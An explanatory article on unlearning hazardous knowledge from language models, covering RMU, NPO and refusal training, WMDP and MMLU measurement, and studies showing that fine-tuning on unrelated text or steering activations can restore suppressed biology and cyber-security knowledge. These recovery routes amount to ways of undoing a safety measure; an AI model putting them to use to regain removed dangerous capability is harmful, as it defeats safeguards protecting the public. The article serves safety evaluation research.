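# Does repairing a model after unlearning bring back the removed capability?

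## What is removed, what is damaged and how it is repaired

Unlearning is further training or editing that aims to remove specific knowledge or skills from a trained language model. Researchers first used it for privacy, because a company that deletes a person's record may still have a model that was trained on it. Safety researchers now also apply it to dangerous knowledge, such as knowledge of pathogens or computer attacks. Unlearning usually damages some of the model's harmless abilities too. More training can restore them, but it might also restore the dangerous knowledge.

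Developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding ways around the refusals. Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark*, an announcement from a research non-profit, argues for unlearning on the grounds that a model cannot reveal knowledge it doesn't have, however cleverly someone asks. Developers could instead leave the material out of the original training data (data filtering), but for an existing model that means retraining from scratch.

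A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of one. Its weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that define the function. They contain whatever the model has learned, but no one can simply look up where a particular piece of knowledge is stored. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes when it makes a prediction from a particular text. They differ for every input, while the weights stay the same from one input to the next.

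The loss measures how wrong the model's predictions are. In ordinary training, it is low when the model gave a high probability to the token that came next. The training program works out which small change to each weight would lower the loss, makes those changes, and repeats. Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to a finished model, using a smaller body of text. A checkpoint is a saved version of the weights. The same weights serve many topics, so a step that makes text about viruses less likely can also alter weights that the model needs for ordinary biology. When unlearning damages harmless skills, this is called collateral damage.

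### The unlearning objective

To steer the edit, a developer assembles two collections of text. The forget set holds examples of what the model should lose, and the retain set holds harmless examples of what it should keep. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, write the general objective as

$$L = L_f + \lambda L_r$$

The forget loss $L_f$ falls as the model gets worse on the forget set, and the retain loss $L_r$ rises as it gets worse on the retain set. Training lowers their weighted sum, and the weight $\lambda$ sets how much performance on the retain set the developer will give up for a given amount of forgetting.

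The retain loss has two common forms. One is the ordinary next-token loss, which continues training the model on harmless text while it unlearns. The other penalises any difference between the model's next-token probabilities on harmless text and those of the original model, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Some methods also penalise distance from the original model directly, and *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) includes this penalty as an optional third term.

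Raising the retain weight $\lambda$ doesn't always make forgetting worse. In an experiment that Xu and colleagues review, where a model had to lose facts about fictional writers, raising $\lambda$ at first improved both general performance and forget quality. Only further increases made forgetting worse. This is probably partly because the test defines forget quality as resemblance to a model that never trained on the facts, so a badly broken model also scores poorly.

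A more basic limit is that the retain term directly protects only what the retain set covers, and protects anything else only by spillover. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) found in *The WMDP Benchmark* that their method worked better when the retain text was quite unlike the forget text, because training on closely related text risked restoring the removed knowledge. As a result, the harmless skills closest to the hazard get the least protection.

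### Three families of method

Gradient ascent trains on the forget text with the sign of the ordinary loss flipped, so each step makes that text less probable. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports that without a retain term, general performance quickly dropped to zero and the output turned to gibberish, which the paper calls catastrophic collapse. Unlike the ordinary loss, which can't go below zero, the flipped loss has no lower limit, and gradient ascent can keep changing the model about as strongly after it has stopped predicting the forget text as it did before.

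Their replacement, negative preference optimization or NPO, keeps the direction of the push and makes it fade:

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)\right], \qquad r = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the current model gives the unwanted answer $y$ after the prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under the original model, $\beta$ is a positive constant, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the forget set. Taking the derivative gives the gradient-ascent step multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$, where $r = \pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. At the start $r = 1$, so the factor is 1 and the two methods take the same step. With $\beta = 1$, the factor is about 0.18 once the answer has fallen to a tenth of its original probability, and it keeps shrinking as the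 probability falls further. Zhang and colleagues proved that the model moves toward collapse exponentially more slowly than with gradient ascent.

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU, is the method of Li and colleagues. It works on activations and leaves the output probabilities to follow:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left\| h_\theta - c\,u \right\|^2 + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\left\| h_\theta - h_{\text{ref}} \right\|^2$$

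In this formula, $h_\theta$ is the current model's activations at one stage of the computation, $h_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model's activations at that stage, $u$ is a fixed random direction, and $c$ is a scale. The first term drives the activations on hazardous text toward an arbitrary point, so the later stages of the model can extract little useful information from them. The second term keeps the activations on harmless text where they were. The formula is the general objective with $\alpha$ in place of $\lambda$.

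Refusal training is the simplest of the three. The developer pairs questions from the forget set with an answer such as "I don't know" and fine-tunes on the pairs, usually alongside ordinary training on the retain set, as *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) describes. This method doesn't train the model to increase any loss, so less can go wrong. But it teaches the model a response without specifically removing the original answer.

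### Removal and suppression

Suppression stops a model from using knowledge its weights still hold, while removal would erase that knowledge from the weights. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) warns that treating the two as interchangeable leads to confusion about what unlearning can achieve.

Researchers disagree about which of the methods above count as removal and which as suppression. Ren and colleagues classify methods by intent, with gradient ascent and NPO aiming at removal, and RMU and refusal training at suppression. They doubt that gradient ascent and NPO achieve removal, since no theory guarantees it and no direct evidence shows it. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, also group methods by intent, but they class gradient ascent and NPO as suppression of output probabilities. They would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for edits that bring a model close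 to one retrained without a precisely specified set of data. Such a set can rarely be specified for dangerous knowledge, because nobody can name every document that taught a model virology, for example. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) adds a level between removal and suppression, where the internal traces are weaker but still present. It places most gradient-based methods at the lowest level, behavioural suppression.

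The Center for AI Safety's announcement, which describes a forerunner of RMU, presents unlearning as removing hazardous knowledge from the model entirely. The full RMU paper is more cautious, saying that because the method edits only a small part of the network, it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

If the knowledge is still in the weights but blocked, repairing the model by training it on harmless text might weaken the block. Recovery is the return of removed knowledge that the later training data did not contain. Relearning, which is less surprising, is acquiring the knowledge again from data that contains it. Many papers use "relearning" for both. Even if the knowledge is truly removed, a capable model may rebuild some of it by combining harmless facts, as *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) points out.

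### Measuring the hazard and the damage

Two multiple-choice tests recur in this research. One is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), from Li and colleagues, which has 3,668 questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cyber security and 408 on chemistry. (The Center for AI Safety's announcement gives 4,157, the count at first release.) Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%, and successful unlearning should lower a model's score to about that level. To avoid publishing anything sensitive, the question writers asked about precursors, neighbours and components of the hazardous knowledge, which makes the test a proxy. A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge. Building a weapon also takes reasoning over many steps, so a high score doesn't show that the model could help anyone do it.

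MMLU is the usual test of whether unlearning has damaged a model's other capabilities. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced it, with 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25% on average.

Li and colleagues' results for Zephyr-7B, a small open model, show both tests at work. Scores are percentages.

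| Test | Before RMU | After RMU |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | 63.7 | 31.2 |
| WMDP, cyber security | 44.0 | 28.2 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 | 57.1 |
| MMLU, college biology | 68.1 | 63.2 |
| MMLU, virology | 52.4 | 25.9 |
| MMLU, computer security | 65.0 | 45.0 |

The MMLU average barely changes, but virology falls to the level of guessing and computer security loses 20 points. If all 57 subjects counted equally, those two losses would lower the average by only 0.8 points, so a developer who checks only the average will conclude that there is little to repair. Other methods in the same comparison did much broader harm. One lowered overall MMLU to 40.7 and still left the biology hazard score at 50.2.

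### Three occasions for repair

Repair is training meant to restore harmless skills, and it can begin during unlearning. The retain term does this by working against any damage to the model's performance on harmless text. The forget loss is applied at the same time, so it works against the hazardous knowledge if that starts to return.

A developer can also repair the model in a separate stage after unlearning. *MUBox* (2025) describes an early design of this kind for classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. The first step, Impair, destroys the model's ability to recognize one category, and the second, Repair, briefly trains it on the remaining data to regain overall performance. *Synthetic Forgetting without Access* (2025) uses the same two steps for classifiers and argues that the second cannot cause relearning because it uses no examples of the forgotten categories. That is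 true by definition if relearning means training on those examples, but the model could still recover the ability without them. For language models, the second stage in *Not Every Change Is Necessary* (2026) moves the edited model back toward the original to restore other abilities while trying to preserve the forgetting. This could also bring back the dangerous knowledge, since the original model had it.

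Somebody else may also repair the model unintentionally by fine-tuning it. For example, a hospital might download an unlearned model and train it on discharge summaries. The staff want better summaries and may never have heard of the edit, but training on medical text may well restore skills that the unlearning damaged. Li and colleagues left later fine-tuning out of the threats that RMU should withstand, because a company that keeps its weights private can apply unlearning last, just before it serves the model. That is reasonable if the company doesn't change the model afterwards, but it doesn't help once the weights are public. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned an unlearned model on the cyber security forget set, the hazard score recovered. This was relearning, because the data contained the removed material, but Barez and colleagues also cite experiments in which harmless, unrelated data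 was enough to restore removed capabilities.

### How recovery can go unnoticed

Suppose a model scores 64% on the biology part of WMDP, and unlearning lowers that to 27%. Its MMLU score has also dropped, from 58% to 50%, so the developer trains it on harmless text until MMLU is back at 57%, then publishes the 27% and the 57% together. Both figures are correct, but the first was measured before the repair and the second after it. Nobody has measured the WMDP score of the repaired model, which is the one people will use. It might still be 27%, or it might have risen to 45%.

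The numbers are invented, but Barez and colleagues observe that current metrics typically assess a model immediately after unlearning and reveal little about what happens later. Xu and colleagues want evaluators to repeat the removal test after any later fine-tuning or merger with another model's weights. The problem is smaller with a retain term, because a test at the end of the run covers removal and repair together. It is worse in the hospital example, because the original developer may never see the later checkpoint and the hospital has no reason to test its discharge-summary model on pathogens.

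The question requires comparing the original, unlearned and repaired checkpoints of one model. If the repair data contains none of the removed material, does the repaired checkpoint do better than the unlearned one on the removed capability, and how much of the gap to the original does it close? When repair happens during unlearning, there is no unrepaired checkpoint, and the closest substitute is a second run with a weaker retain term or none. A higher multiple-choice score isn't enough to show that the capability has returned, since such scores can change for reasons other than knowledge. It helps to apply the same repair to a fourth model that never learned the material, because any gain in that model cannot be recovery.

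## How to tell a recovered capability from a newly learned one

Suppose the WMDP biology score in the invented example above rose from 27% to 45% after repair. Repair may have recovered knowledge that was still in the weights. But the repair data might have taught the model some of the answers, or the model might have become better at multiple-choice tests in general. Unlearning might also have damaged the model so badly that it could hardly answer anything, in which case repair would have raised every score. Testing these explanations requires controls, but chance can be ruled out without them. With 1,273 biology questions, a model that only guesses will score within about 2.4 points of 25% about 95% of the time, so an 18-point rise isn't luck.

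### Training data that cannot teach the answers

The obvious precaution is to keep the removed material out of the repair data, but this is difficult because the test and the forget set don't cover the same facts. *SHRED* (2026), which proposes an unlearning method, checks whether any longer word from each correct WMDP answer appears anywhere in the forget text that accompanies the benchmark. At least one did for 92.9% of the biology answers but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity answers, and many of those cybersecurity matches were coincidences. Repair data that doesn't overlap with the forget set may therefore still contain the tested facts.

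One way to tell recovery from new learning is to train the model on a subject that can't teach it the removed knowledge, such as school mathematics when the removed knowledge is virology. If its virology score then rises, it didn't learn the virology from that training. If the score doesn't rise, the knowledge may be gone, or the training may have been too remote from virology to disturb whatever was blocking the knowledge.

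### Deeb and Roger's test with independent facts

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) instead train on facts as similar as possible to the tested ones. They start with a collection of facts that a model knows and that can't be inferred from one another. For example, knowing that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 doesn't help anyone date the release of Pac-Man. They apply unlearning to the whole collection, split it at random into two parts, T and V, retrain the unlearned model on T, and test it on V. Since T contains no information about V, any accuracy on V above guessing must come from knowledge that remained in the weights after unlearning. Because the unlearning treated both parts alike, teaching the model to answer questions about T again may also undo whatever stops it from answering questions about V.

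The standard behind the test is strict. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let $\theta$ be the original weights and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. The unlearning has fully removed the fact only if

$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, or how much one quantity reveals about the other. If the true answer had been 1949 and the model had learned that instead, the weights after unlearning should look no different, apart from the randomness of training. Nobody can compute this for a model with billions of weights, so accuracy on V stands in for it. High accuracy means that the weights must still carry the information. Accuracy near the level of guessing means only that they probably don't.

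Deeb and Roger built four collections. Three covered material that the model, usually Llama 3 8B, had learned in its original training: the years of twentieth-century events, MMLU subjects in groups that share little, and the roughly one quarter of WMDP's biology and cyber security questions left after aggressive filtering for overlap. The fourth contained random birth years for invented people, which they first taught the model by fine-tuning. They then applied three unlearning methods to each collection: RMU, gradient ascent plus a retain term, and training on wrong answers.

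For the three collections from the original training, retraining on T brought the unlearned model's accuracy on V to at least 88% of what the original model reached after the same retraining, whichever unlearning method was used. This figure covers edits that lowered accuracy on harmless questions by at most 5%, but stronger edits weren't much better at preventing recovery. In one series on historical dates, RMU lowered accuracy on the harmless questions to 25%, and retraining still brought accuracy on the dates back to a high level.

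The 88% is the retrained model's score divided by the original model's score. It slightly overstates how much of the lost accuracy returned, because guessing alone gets a quarter of the questions right. Suppose the original model scores 80%, the unlearned one 25% and the retrained one 70.4%. The ratio is 88%, but the retrained model has regained 45.4 of the 55 percentage points lost, which is 83%. A model that only guessed would still have a ratio of 31%.

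The result shows that these methods left most of the tested facts in the weights. It is weaker evidence about repair, because T came from the forget set, and a developer trying to restore harmless skills would avoid that data.

The birthdays are an exception. Their ratio was high again after RMU, but below 35% after the other two methods, which isn't far above guessing. An earlier version of the paper reported that the birthdays came back too, but the result changed after a reviewer's question led Deeb and Roger to find and remove duplicate names with different birthdays. They suspect that fine-tuning adds knowledge in a shallow way that later training can easily reverse. The randomness of the birthdays may also matter, since a model has to memorise each one separately, but the exact years of historical events are nearly as isolated and did come back. Whatever the reason, experiments that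 teach a model invented facts and then remove them may make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for knowledge from the original training.

Deeb and Roger also tried the test on a model that they knew still contained the facts. They taught it birthdays to 98% accuracy, then trained it to hide some of them while keeping the facts in the weights. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%. Retraining on some of the hidden birthdays brought accuracy on the rest back to 83%, about the same as the 82% the model had scored on birthdays it hadn't been trained to hide. So when retraining doesn't fully restore a model's original score, the facts it still gets wrong may remain in the weights.

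Even if retraining on T recovered none of V, that wouldn't prove the unlearning method had removed V. The method might have hidden each fact in a different part of the model, so that retraining on T didn't restore the facts in V. The test also works only for facts that can be learned separately. A skill such as programming is hard to split into two parts so that learning one doesn't help with the other, and much of what makes a model dangerous in cybersecurity is a skill of this kind.

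### The same training on other models

Training on multiple-choice questions can improve a model's test-taking as well as its knowledge. To check for this, researchers can give the original model the same training and see whether its score also rises. Deeb and Roger did this, which is why their ratio compares two retrained models. The control is useful but incomplete. The original model already has the knowledge and the test-taking skill, so it may have little room to improve, while an unlearned model that has lost the habit of answering could gain a lot from the same training.

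A better comparison is a model that never had the knowledge. Deeb and Roger retrained a model that had never seen the invented birthdays, and its accuracy on V was 31.2% in the best of several training runs, against 25% for guessing. A small excess over 25% isn't surprising when only the best run is counted. They report this control only for the birthdays. The same control for the historical dates would need a capable language model that had never read about the twentieth century, so the claim that those facts are independent rests on judgement. A sceptic could suspect that, in the collections without this control, retraining on T taught the model something about V. New learning can't explain the RMU result on the birthdays, because the control rules out any large gain from it.

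Such suspicions are reasonable. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a case where the assumption of independence failed. The researchers trained Phi-1.5, a small model released before the TOFU benchmark existed, on some of TOFU's questions about invented authors. Its accuracy rose significantly on other TOFU questions whose answers it shouldn't have been able to infer. Feng and colleagues attribute this to accidental regularities in the benchmark. An unlearned model could pick up the same regularities, and without a control model that never learned the answers, its higher score would look like recovery.

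When the facts to be unlearned are invented, anyone can train a model that has never seen them. *Does routine compression undo LLM unlearning?*, a 2026 project posted on the forum LessWrong, uses such a model as its baseline for zero recovery. A model trained on all of TOFU, a dataset of invented facts, gave the correct forget-set answers a probability of 0.881, and a model that had never seen the forget set gave them 0.116. If later training brings an unlearned model up to 0.116, nothing has returned on this scale, even though the probability has risen. For dangerous knowledge, the nearest equivalent is a model trained from scratch on data filtered to remove that knowledge.

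### The share of the gap recovered

To compare results across models, researchers can calculate how much of the lost score came back:

$$R = \frac{S_{\text{after}} - S_{\text{unlearned}}}{S_{\text{original}} - S_{\text{unlearned}}}$$

Here $S_{\text{original}}$ is the hazard score before unlearning, $S_{\text{unlearned}}$ is the score just after unlearning, and $S_{\text{after}}$ is the score after the later training. $R$ is 0 if the later training recovered none of the lost score and 1 if it restored the original score.

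In an August 2026 study posted on LessWrong, the author trained six unlearned checkpoints of Llama-3-8B on school mathematics and measured their WMDP biology and MMLU scores before and after. The original model scored 73.2% on WMDP biology. GradDiff combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on a retain set, IDK-AP is refusal training with an extra term that protects normal answers, and ILU marks variants designed to withstand later fine-tuning. The last column shows the result of applying the formula to the study's scores, which are percentages.

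| Checkpoint | WMDP biology, before and after mathematics | MMLU, before and after mathematics | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1 → 69.5 | 62.5 → 59.2 | 92% |
| RMU with ILU | 34.0 → 57.8 | 65.3 → 59.4 | 61% |
| NPO | 26.8 → 49.3 | 54.6 → 52.8 | 48% |
| NPO with ILU | 27.2 → 44.3 | 54.7 → 57.1 | 37% |
| IDK-AP | 35.2 → 40.4 | 47.3 → 41.1 | 14% |
| GradDiff | 26.4 → 54.1 | 24.9 → 54.7 | 59% |

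For RMU, the calculation is (69.5 − 28.1) / (73.2 − 28.1) = 41.4 / 45.1, or about 92%. School mathematics can't have taught the model this biology, and MMLU fell by 3.3 points, so a general repair doesn't explain the gain. Most likely, the knowledge had stayed in the weights and the new training weakened the block on it. MMLU could have missed some repair, because Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) found in *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* that unlearning can destroy harmless knowledge that standard benchmarks don't cover. But restoring a little of that knowledge seems unlikely to raise the biology score by 41 points while MMLU falls.

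The GradDiff result is harder to interpret. Before the mathematics training, this checkpoint scored 24.9% on MMLU, no better than guessing, so unlearning had severely damaged the model's general ability. Afterwards, its MMLU score was 29.8 points higher, and its WMDP biology score had risen 27.7 points to 54.1%. General repair may explain the WMDP gain, since a model that can again understand questions and rule out implausible options will do better on any test. Estimating how much of the 54.1% reflects hazardous knowledge would require the WMDP biology score of a model that scores about 55% on MMLU but has never seen the dangerous material. The distinction may not matter much to someone who downloads the repaired model, because both abilities are back.

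All six hazard scores rose, but the author discounts the gain for GradDiff, for the reason above, and the gain for NPO with ILU, because that checkpoint writes incoherent text whatever the input. The plain NPO checkpoint does the same, yet the author counts its gain as recovery. For consistency, that gain should probably be discounted too. That leaves two RMU checkpoints with large gains and one refusal-trained checkpoint with a small one.

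It also isn't clear how far the pattern extends beyond these checkpoints. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve unlearning methods on the same base model and found that activation-based methods such as RMU were generally more robust to training on unrelated tasks than methods like NPO. In the LessWrong study, RMU was less robust than NPO. Differences in the training tasks or checkpoints may explain the conflicting results.

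### When multiple-choice scores mislead

All of these results except the TOFU probabilities rest on multiple-choice scores, which can change a lot even when what a model knows changes little. *Leak@k* (2025) describes an experiment that added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", to WMDP biology questions. The original model chose it 12.4% of the time, the RMU model 62.5% and the NPO model 94.2%. The standard test has no such option, so the evaluator takes whichever of the four answers has the highest probability, even if all four are very unlikely and nearly equally so. Later training that shifts those probabilities slightly can then change many answers.

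*Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026), which studies models that handle images as well as text, includes several checks that help distinguish recovery from new learning. One measures how far the correct option scores above or below the best wrong one, which shows whether a changed answer reflects a large shift or a small one. Another rotates the options so that each appears once as A, B, C and D, because a model that always picks B will then score about 25%, whatever knowledge it has.

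A third check looks at where the correct option ranks among the four. If the knowledge is gone, the correct option should come first, second, third and last about equally often. With $N$ questions, and $n_r$ of them placing the correct option at rank $r$, the test statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{r=1}^{4} \frac{(n_r - N/4)^2}{N/4}$$

Suppose that over 100 four-option questions, a model ranks the correct option last 40 times and in each of the other three places 20 times. $\chi^2$ is 12, and guessing would give a value above 7.8 only one time in twenty. The model is avoiding the right answers, so it must still be able to tell them apart from the wrong ones, even though its score of 20% looks like thorough unlearning.

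Whether a capability appears to have returned also depends on how multiple-choice answers are scored. An evaluator can compare the probabilities of the letters A to D, or the average log-probability of each answer's text. Feng and colleagues retrained unlearned models and scored them both ways on WMDP biology. The models tended to return to their original accuracy when scored by letter but not when scored by text, and the shortfall was especially clear for the NPO models. The same checkpoint could therefore count as a failure of unlearning under one method and a success under the other. Fan and colleagues found that multiple-choice accuracy often overstates how well unlearning has worked and hides damage to the model's writing, so they recommend adding questions that the model answers in its own words.

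In a separate test, the LessWrong study directly compared the models' chosen answers with their written ones. The author changed the internal activations of the RMU checkpoints without further training, and their hazard scores rose substantially. The author then read the models' responses to questions where the answer had changed. Only 40% of responses for RMU, and 47% for its ILU variant, gave reasoning that supported the correct answer. In the rest, the explanation contradicted the chosen answer, didn't support it, or made no sense.

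Unlearning had left the models poor at explaining anything, which partly explains those figures. Even on questions that the same checkpoints had answered correctly all along, only 60 to 63% of the responses held up. The samples were small, but the author saw a similar pattern in an even smaller check after the mathematics training, which suggests that RMU's 92% overstates how much usable knowledge came back.

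### Models too damaged to recover

A test of recovery can also make unlearning look better than it is. If the edit has ruined the model, later training may fail to raise the hazard score, and a developer could mistake this for resistance. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) show this in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* with 11 unlearned checkpoints of Llama-3.1-8B. They trained each checkpoint briefly on text from the forget set, which tests relearning, but a recovery test can mislead in the same way. Three of the checkpoints show the range of outcomes. Obliviate is an unlearning method that barely changed this model. The MMLU figures leave out the three subjects closest to the hazard.

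| Checkpoint | WMDP biology, before and after relearning | MMLU, before and after relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Obliviate | 70.0 → 70.7 | 65.9 → 66.7 |
| RMU | 32.9 → 69.4 | 64.7 → 64.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7 → 24.7 | 26.8 → 28.7 |

The original model scored 69.8 on WMDP biology and 65.7 on the MMLU subjects. The RMU model regained nearly everything it had lost. The Obliviate model gained almost nothing because it had lost nothing, and its share of the gap is meaningless because the formula divides 0.7 by −0.2 and gives −350%. The gradient ascent model's MMLU score shows that it can no longer answer ordinary questions either, so its share of exactly 0% doesn't make gradient ascent the most robust of the three methods.

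A collapsed model that regains nothing in one test may not be safe. When Ataee and Triantafillou repeated the experiment on Zephyr-7B, the checkpoint that gradient ascent had ruined regained an average of 16.5 points across biology and cyber security. Deeb and Roger's strongest RMU edits also caused severe general damage, but the model still recovered the historical dates.

TRIAGE itself is a way to look for such differences inside the model. For each weight $\theta_i$ and a body of text $C$, it computes

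$$\hat F_i(C) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x \in C}\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2$$

where $\mathcal{L}(x)$ is the model's loss on a passage $x$. The value is large if a small change to that weight would strongly affect the predictions. Ataee and Triantafillou then measure how much the whole set of values shifts between the original and the unlearned model. Across the 11 checkpoints, a larger shift on the forget text went with a larger gain from relearning (Spearman rank correlation 0.65, p = 0.030).

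That correlation is little help in predicting which edits will last. Three of the 11 checkpoints had barely changed, so they had nothing to regain and rank lowest on both measures. Among the five that had changed without collapsing, the published figures give a rank correlation of about −0.3, but five points are too few to conclude anything. The shift on ordinary text is more useful for detecting collapse. It was between 11 and 15% for the three collapsed checkpoints and at most 2.2% for the other eight. But an MMLU test would also have identified the collapsed checkpoints, since all three scored within about two points of guessing.

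## Theory: why relearning one thing can restore another

The idea that practising one thing can bring back another predates language models. *Free-Lunch Learning* (Stone and Jupp, 2007) describes an experiment in which people learned the positions of letters on a scrambled keyboard, forgot some of them, and then relearned a portion. Their memory for the other letters also improved, though not every study of human memory finds this effect. Stone and Jupp call it free-lunch learning and prove that it also occurs in very simple neural networks. Similarly, repairing a model's harmless skills after unlearning could bring back the dangerous knowledge that was removed.

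### Free-lunch learning in linear networks

Their network has $n$ inputs connected directly to one output, which is a weighted sum of the inputs, $y = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n$, or $w \cdot x$ for short. The network learns a set of associations, each pairing an input vector $x$ with a desired output. Half of them, say, form group A and the rest group B. The network first learns both groups perfectly. Random noise then shifts the weights, so it partly forgets both. It relearns only A, and the question is whether this also reduces its error on B.

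The proof assumes that the network has at least as many weights as associations, so that some setting of the weights satisfies all of them. It also assumes that the noise is equally likely to push the weights in any direction, whatever the network has learned, and that relearning continues until A is perfect again. Ordinary gradient steps then take the weights to the nearest point at which A is perfect.

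With two weights and one association in each group, the process can be drawn in two dimensions. Each setting of the weights is a point, and the settings that give the right output for one association form a straight line. The lines for A and B cross at the original weights. Forgetting moves the weights to a random point on a circle around the crossing, and relearning A moves them straight to the nearest point on A's line. Since the crossing is also on A's line, this move can't take the weights farther from the crossing. It usually also brings them closer to B's line, which reduces the error on B. Sometimes forgetting leaves the weights almost on B's line, and then relearning A makes B worse. Averaged over possible pairs of associations, B improves 68% of the time. If the lines cross at right angles, relearning A doesn't change the error on B, because the weights move parallel to B's line.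 Stone (2007), in *Distributed Representations Accelerate Evolution of Adaptive Behaviours*, therefore lists lines that don't cross at right angles as a general requirement for the effect.

Larger networks make recovery more reliable. If both groups of associations grow in proportion to the number of weights, lucky and unlucky cases average out, and the total error on B falls with probability approaching 1. A single association in B can still get worse.

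When the inputs are random, the expected share of B's error that disappears is the number of relearned associations divided by the number of weights. Relearning 90 associations removes 90% of B's error on average in a network with 100 weights, but only 9% in a network with 1,000. This formula doesn't carry over directly to language models, because passages about virology and ordinary biology have a lot in common, whereas random inputs barely overlap in a large network, and because an unlearning edit isn't random noise. Applied literally, the formula would give a recovery of only 0.1% for a million relearned items and a billion weights.

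Stone and Jupp distinguish their effect from ordinary generalisation, where learning A helps with B because the two follow the same pattern. In their work, the associations are random, so A contains no information about B, and any improvement on B must come from what the weights still held. For example, they suggest that if unicycling and French used the same neurons, someone who had forgotten both might improve their French by relearning to unicycle. Deeb and Roger's test with independent facts relies on the same reasoning.

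They also prove that learning a new group of associations instead of A leads to less recovery on average. The old associations are all consistent with the original weights, so relearning some of them moves the weights back toward their original values, while learning new ones also pulls the weights in other directions. If this carries over to repair, training that restores old harmless skills should bring back more of the removed knowledge than training on an unfamiliar subject.

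### Forgetting by decay reverses the effect

A year later, *Falling towards Forgetfulness* (Stone and Jupp, 2008) changed a single assumption. All the weights shrink towards zero by the same factor $r$ instead of drifting at random. Under this assumption, relearning A makes B worse on average.

After the shrinkage, every output is $r$ times its correct value, so the outputs for B are too small but still have the right signs and relative sizes. Relearning A changes the weights, which also changes the outputs for B. Whatever A requires, the desired outputs for B are as likely to be positive as negative, so the change is as likely to push an output the wrong way as the right way, and the average squared error goes up. For a network with 100 weights and 50 associations in each group, the predicted increase is $(1-r)^2$ per association. That equals the error the shrinkage caused, so relearning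 A doubles the error on B.

*Free-lunch learning and directional distributions in artificial neural networks* (Jupp and Stone, 2008) compares the two kinds of forgetting. In large networks, B almost always improves after random drift and almost never after decay. The result therefore depends on how the network forgot, as well as on its storing many things in the same weights. Unlearning differs from both drift and decay because it is a deliberate change aimed at particular outputs.

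### A worked example with two weights

A tiny network can illustrate what a deliberate change does, though it is not a model of a language model. Its harmless input is (1, 0), its hazardous input is (0.8, 0.6) and its original weights are (1, 1). Both inputs have length 1, and their overlap, the sum of the products of their matching components, is 0.8. The harmless output is 1 and the hazardous output is 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4.

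| Stage | Weights | Harmless output | Hazardous output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 1) | 1 | 1.4 |
| After removal | (−0.12, 0.16) | −0.12 | 0 |
| After repair | (1, 0.16) | 1 | 0.896 |

The removal step makes the smallest change to the weights that brings the hazardous output to zero, which is to subtract 1.4 times the hazardous input. This also ruins the harmless output. The repair step then makes the smallest change that restores the harmless output, without using the hazardous input. It only has to move the first weight back to 1, but the hazardous output also depends on that weight, so it rises to 0.896, 64% of its original value.

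The 64% is the square of the overlap. Write $c$ for the overlap and $y$ for the original hazardous output. Removal lowers the harmless output by $cy$. Repair adds $cy$ times the harmless input to the weights, which raises the hazardous output by

$$c \times cy = c^2y$$

An overlap of 0.5 would bring back 25%, and an overlap of 0.95 about 90%. With no overlap, removal does no collateral damage, so repair has nothing to restore.

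This result needs the same control as an experiment. A network that starts from zero weights and learns only the harmless association ends up at (1, 0), and its hazardous output is 0.8 even though it never saw the hazardous association. The repaired network's hazardous output might therefore come from the harmless task alone rather than from the old weights. Changing the original second weight from 1 to −3 separates the two explanations. The hazardous output then starts at −1, and the same removal and repair bring it back to −0.64, again 64% of the original. The network that never learned the hazardous association still gives +0.8, so the part that returns comes from the old weights.

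A developer could also remove the hazardous output by changing only the second weight, from 1 to −1.33. The harmless output stays at 1, so it needs no repair, and further training on the harmless input changes nothing. This edit has size 2.33, compared with 1.4 for the smallest edit that removes the hazardous output. In general, the size is $y/\sqrt{1-c^2}$, which grows without limit as the two inputs become more alike. At an overlap of 0.99, it is about seven times the size of the smallest edit.

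Alternating between removal and repair gradually approaches the same weights. Each round reduces the hazardous output to 64% of its previous value, so it is 0.896 after the first repair, 0.573 after the second and 0.367 after the third. In this network, repairing during removal can therefore produce quite a different result from repairing once afterwards. Several unlearning methods aim for this kind of selective edit in real models.

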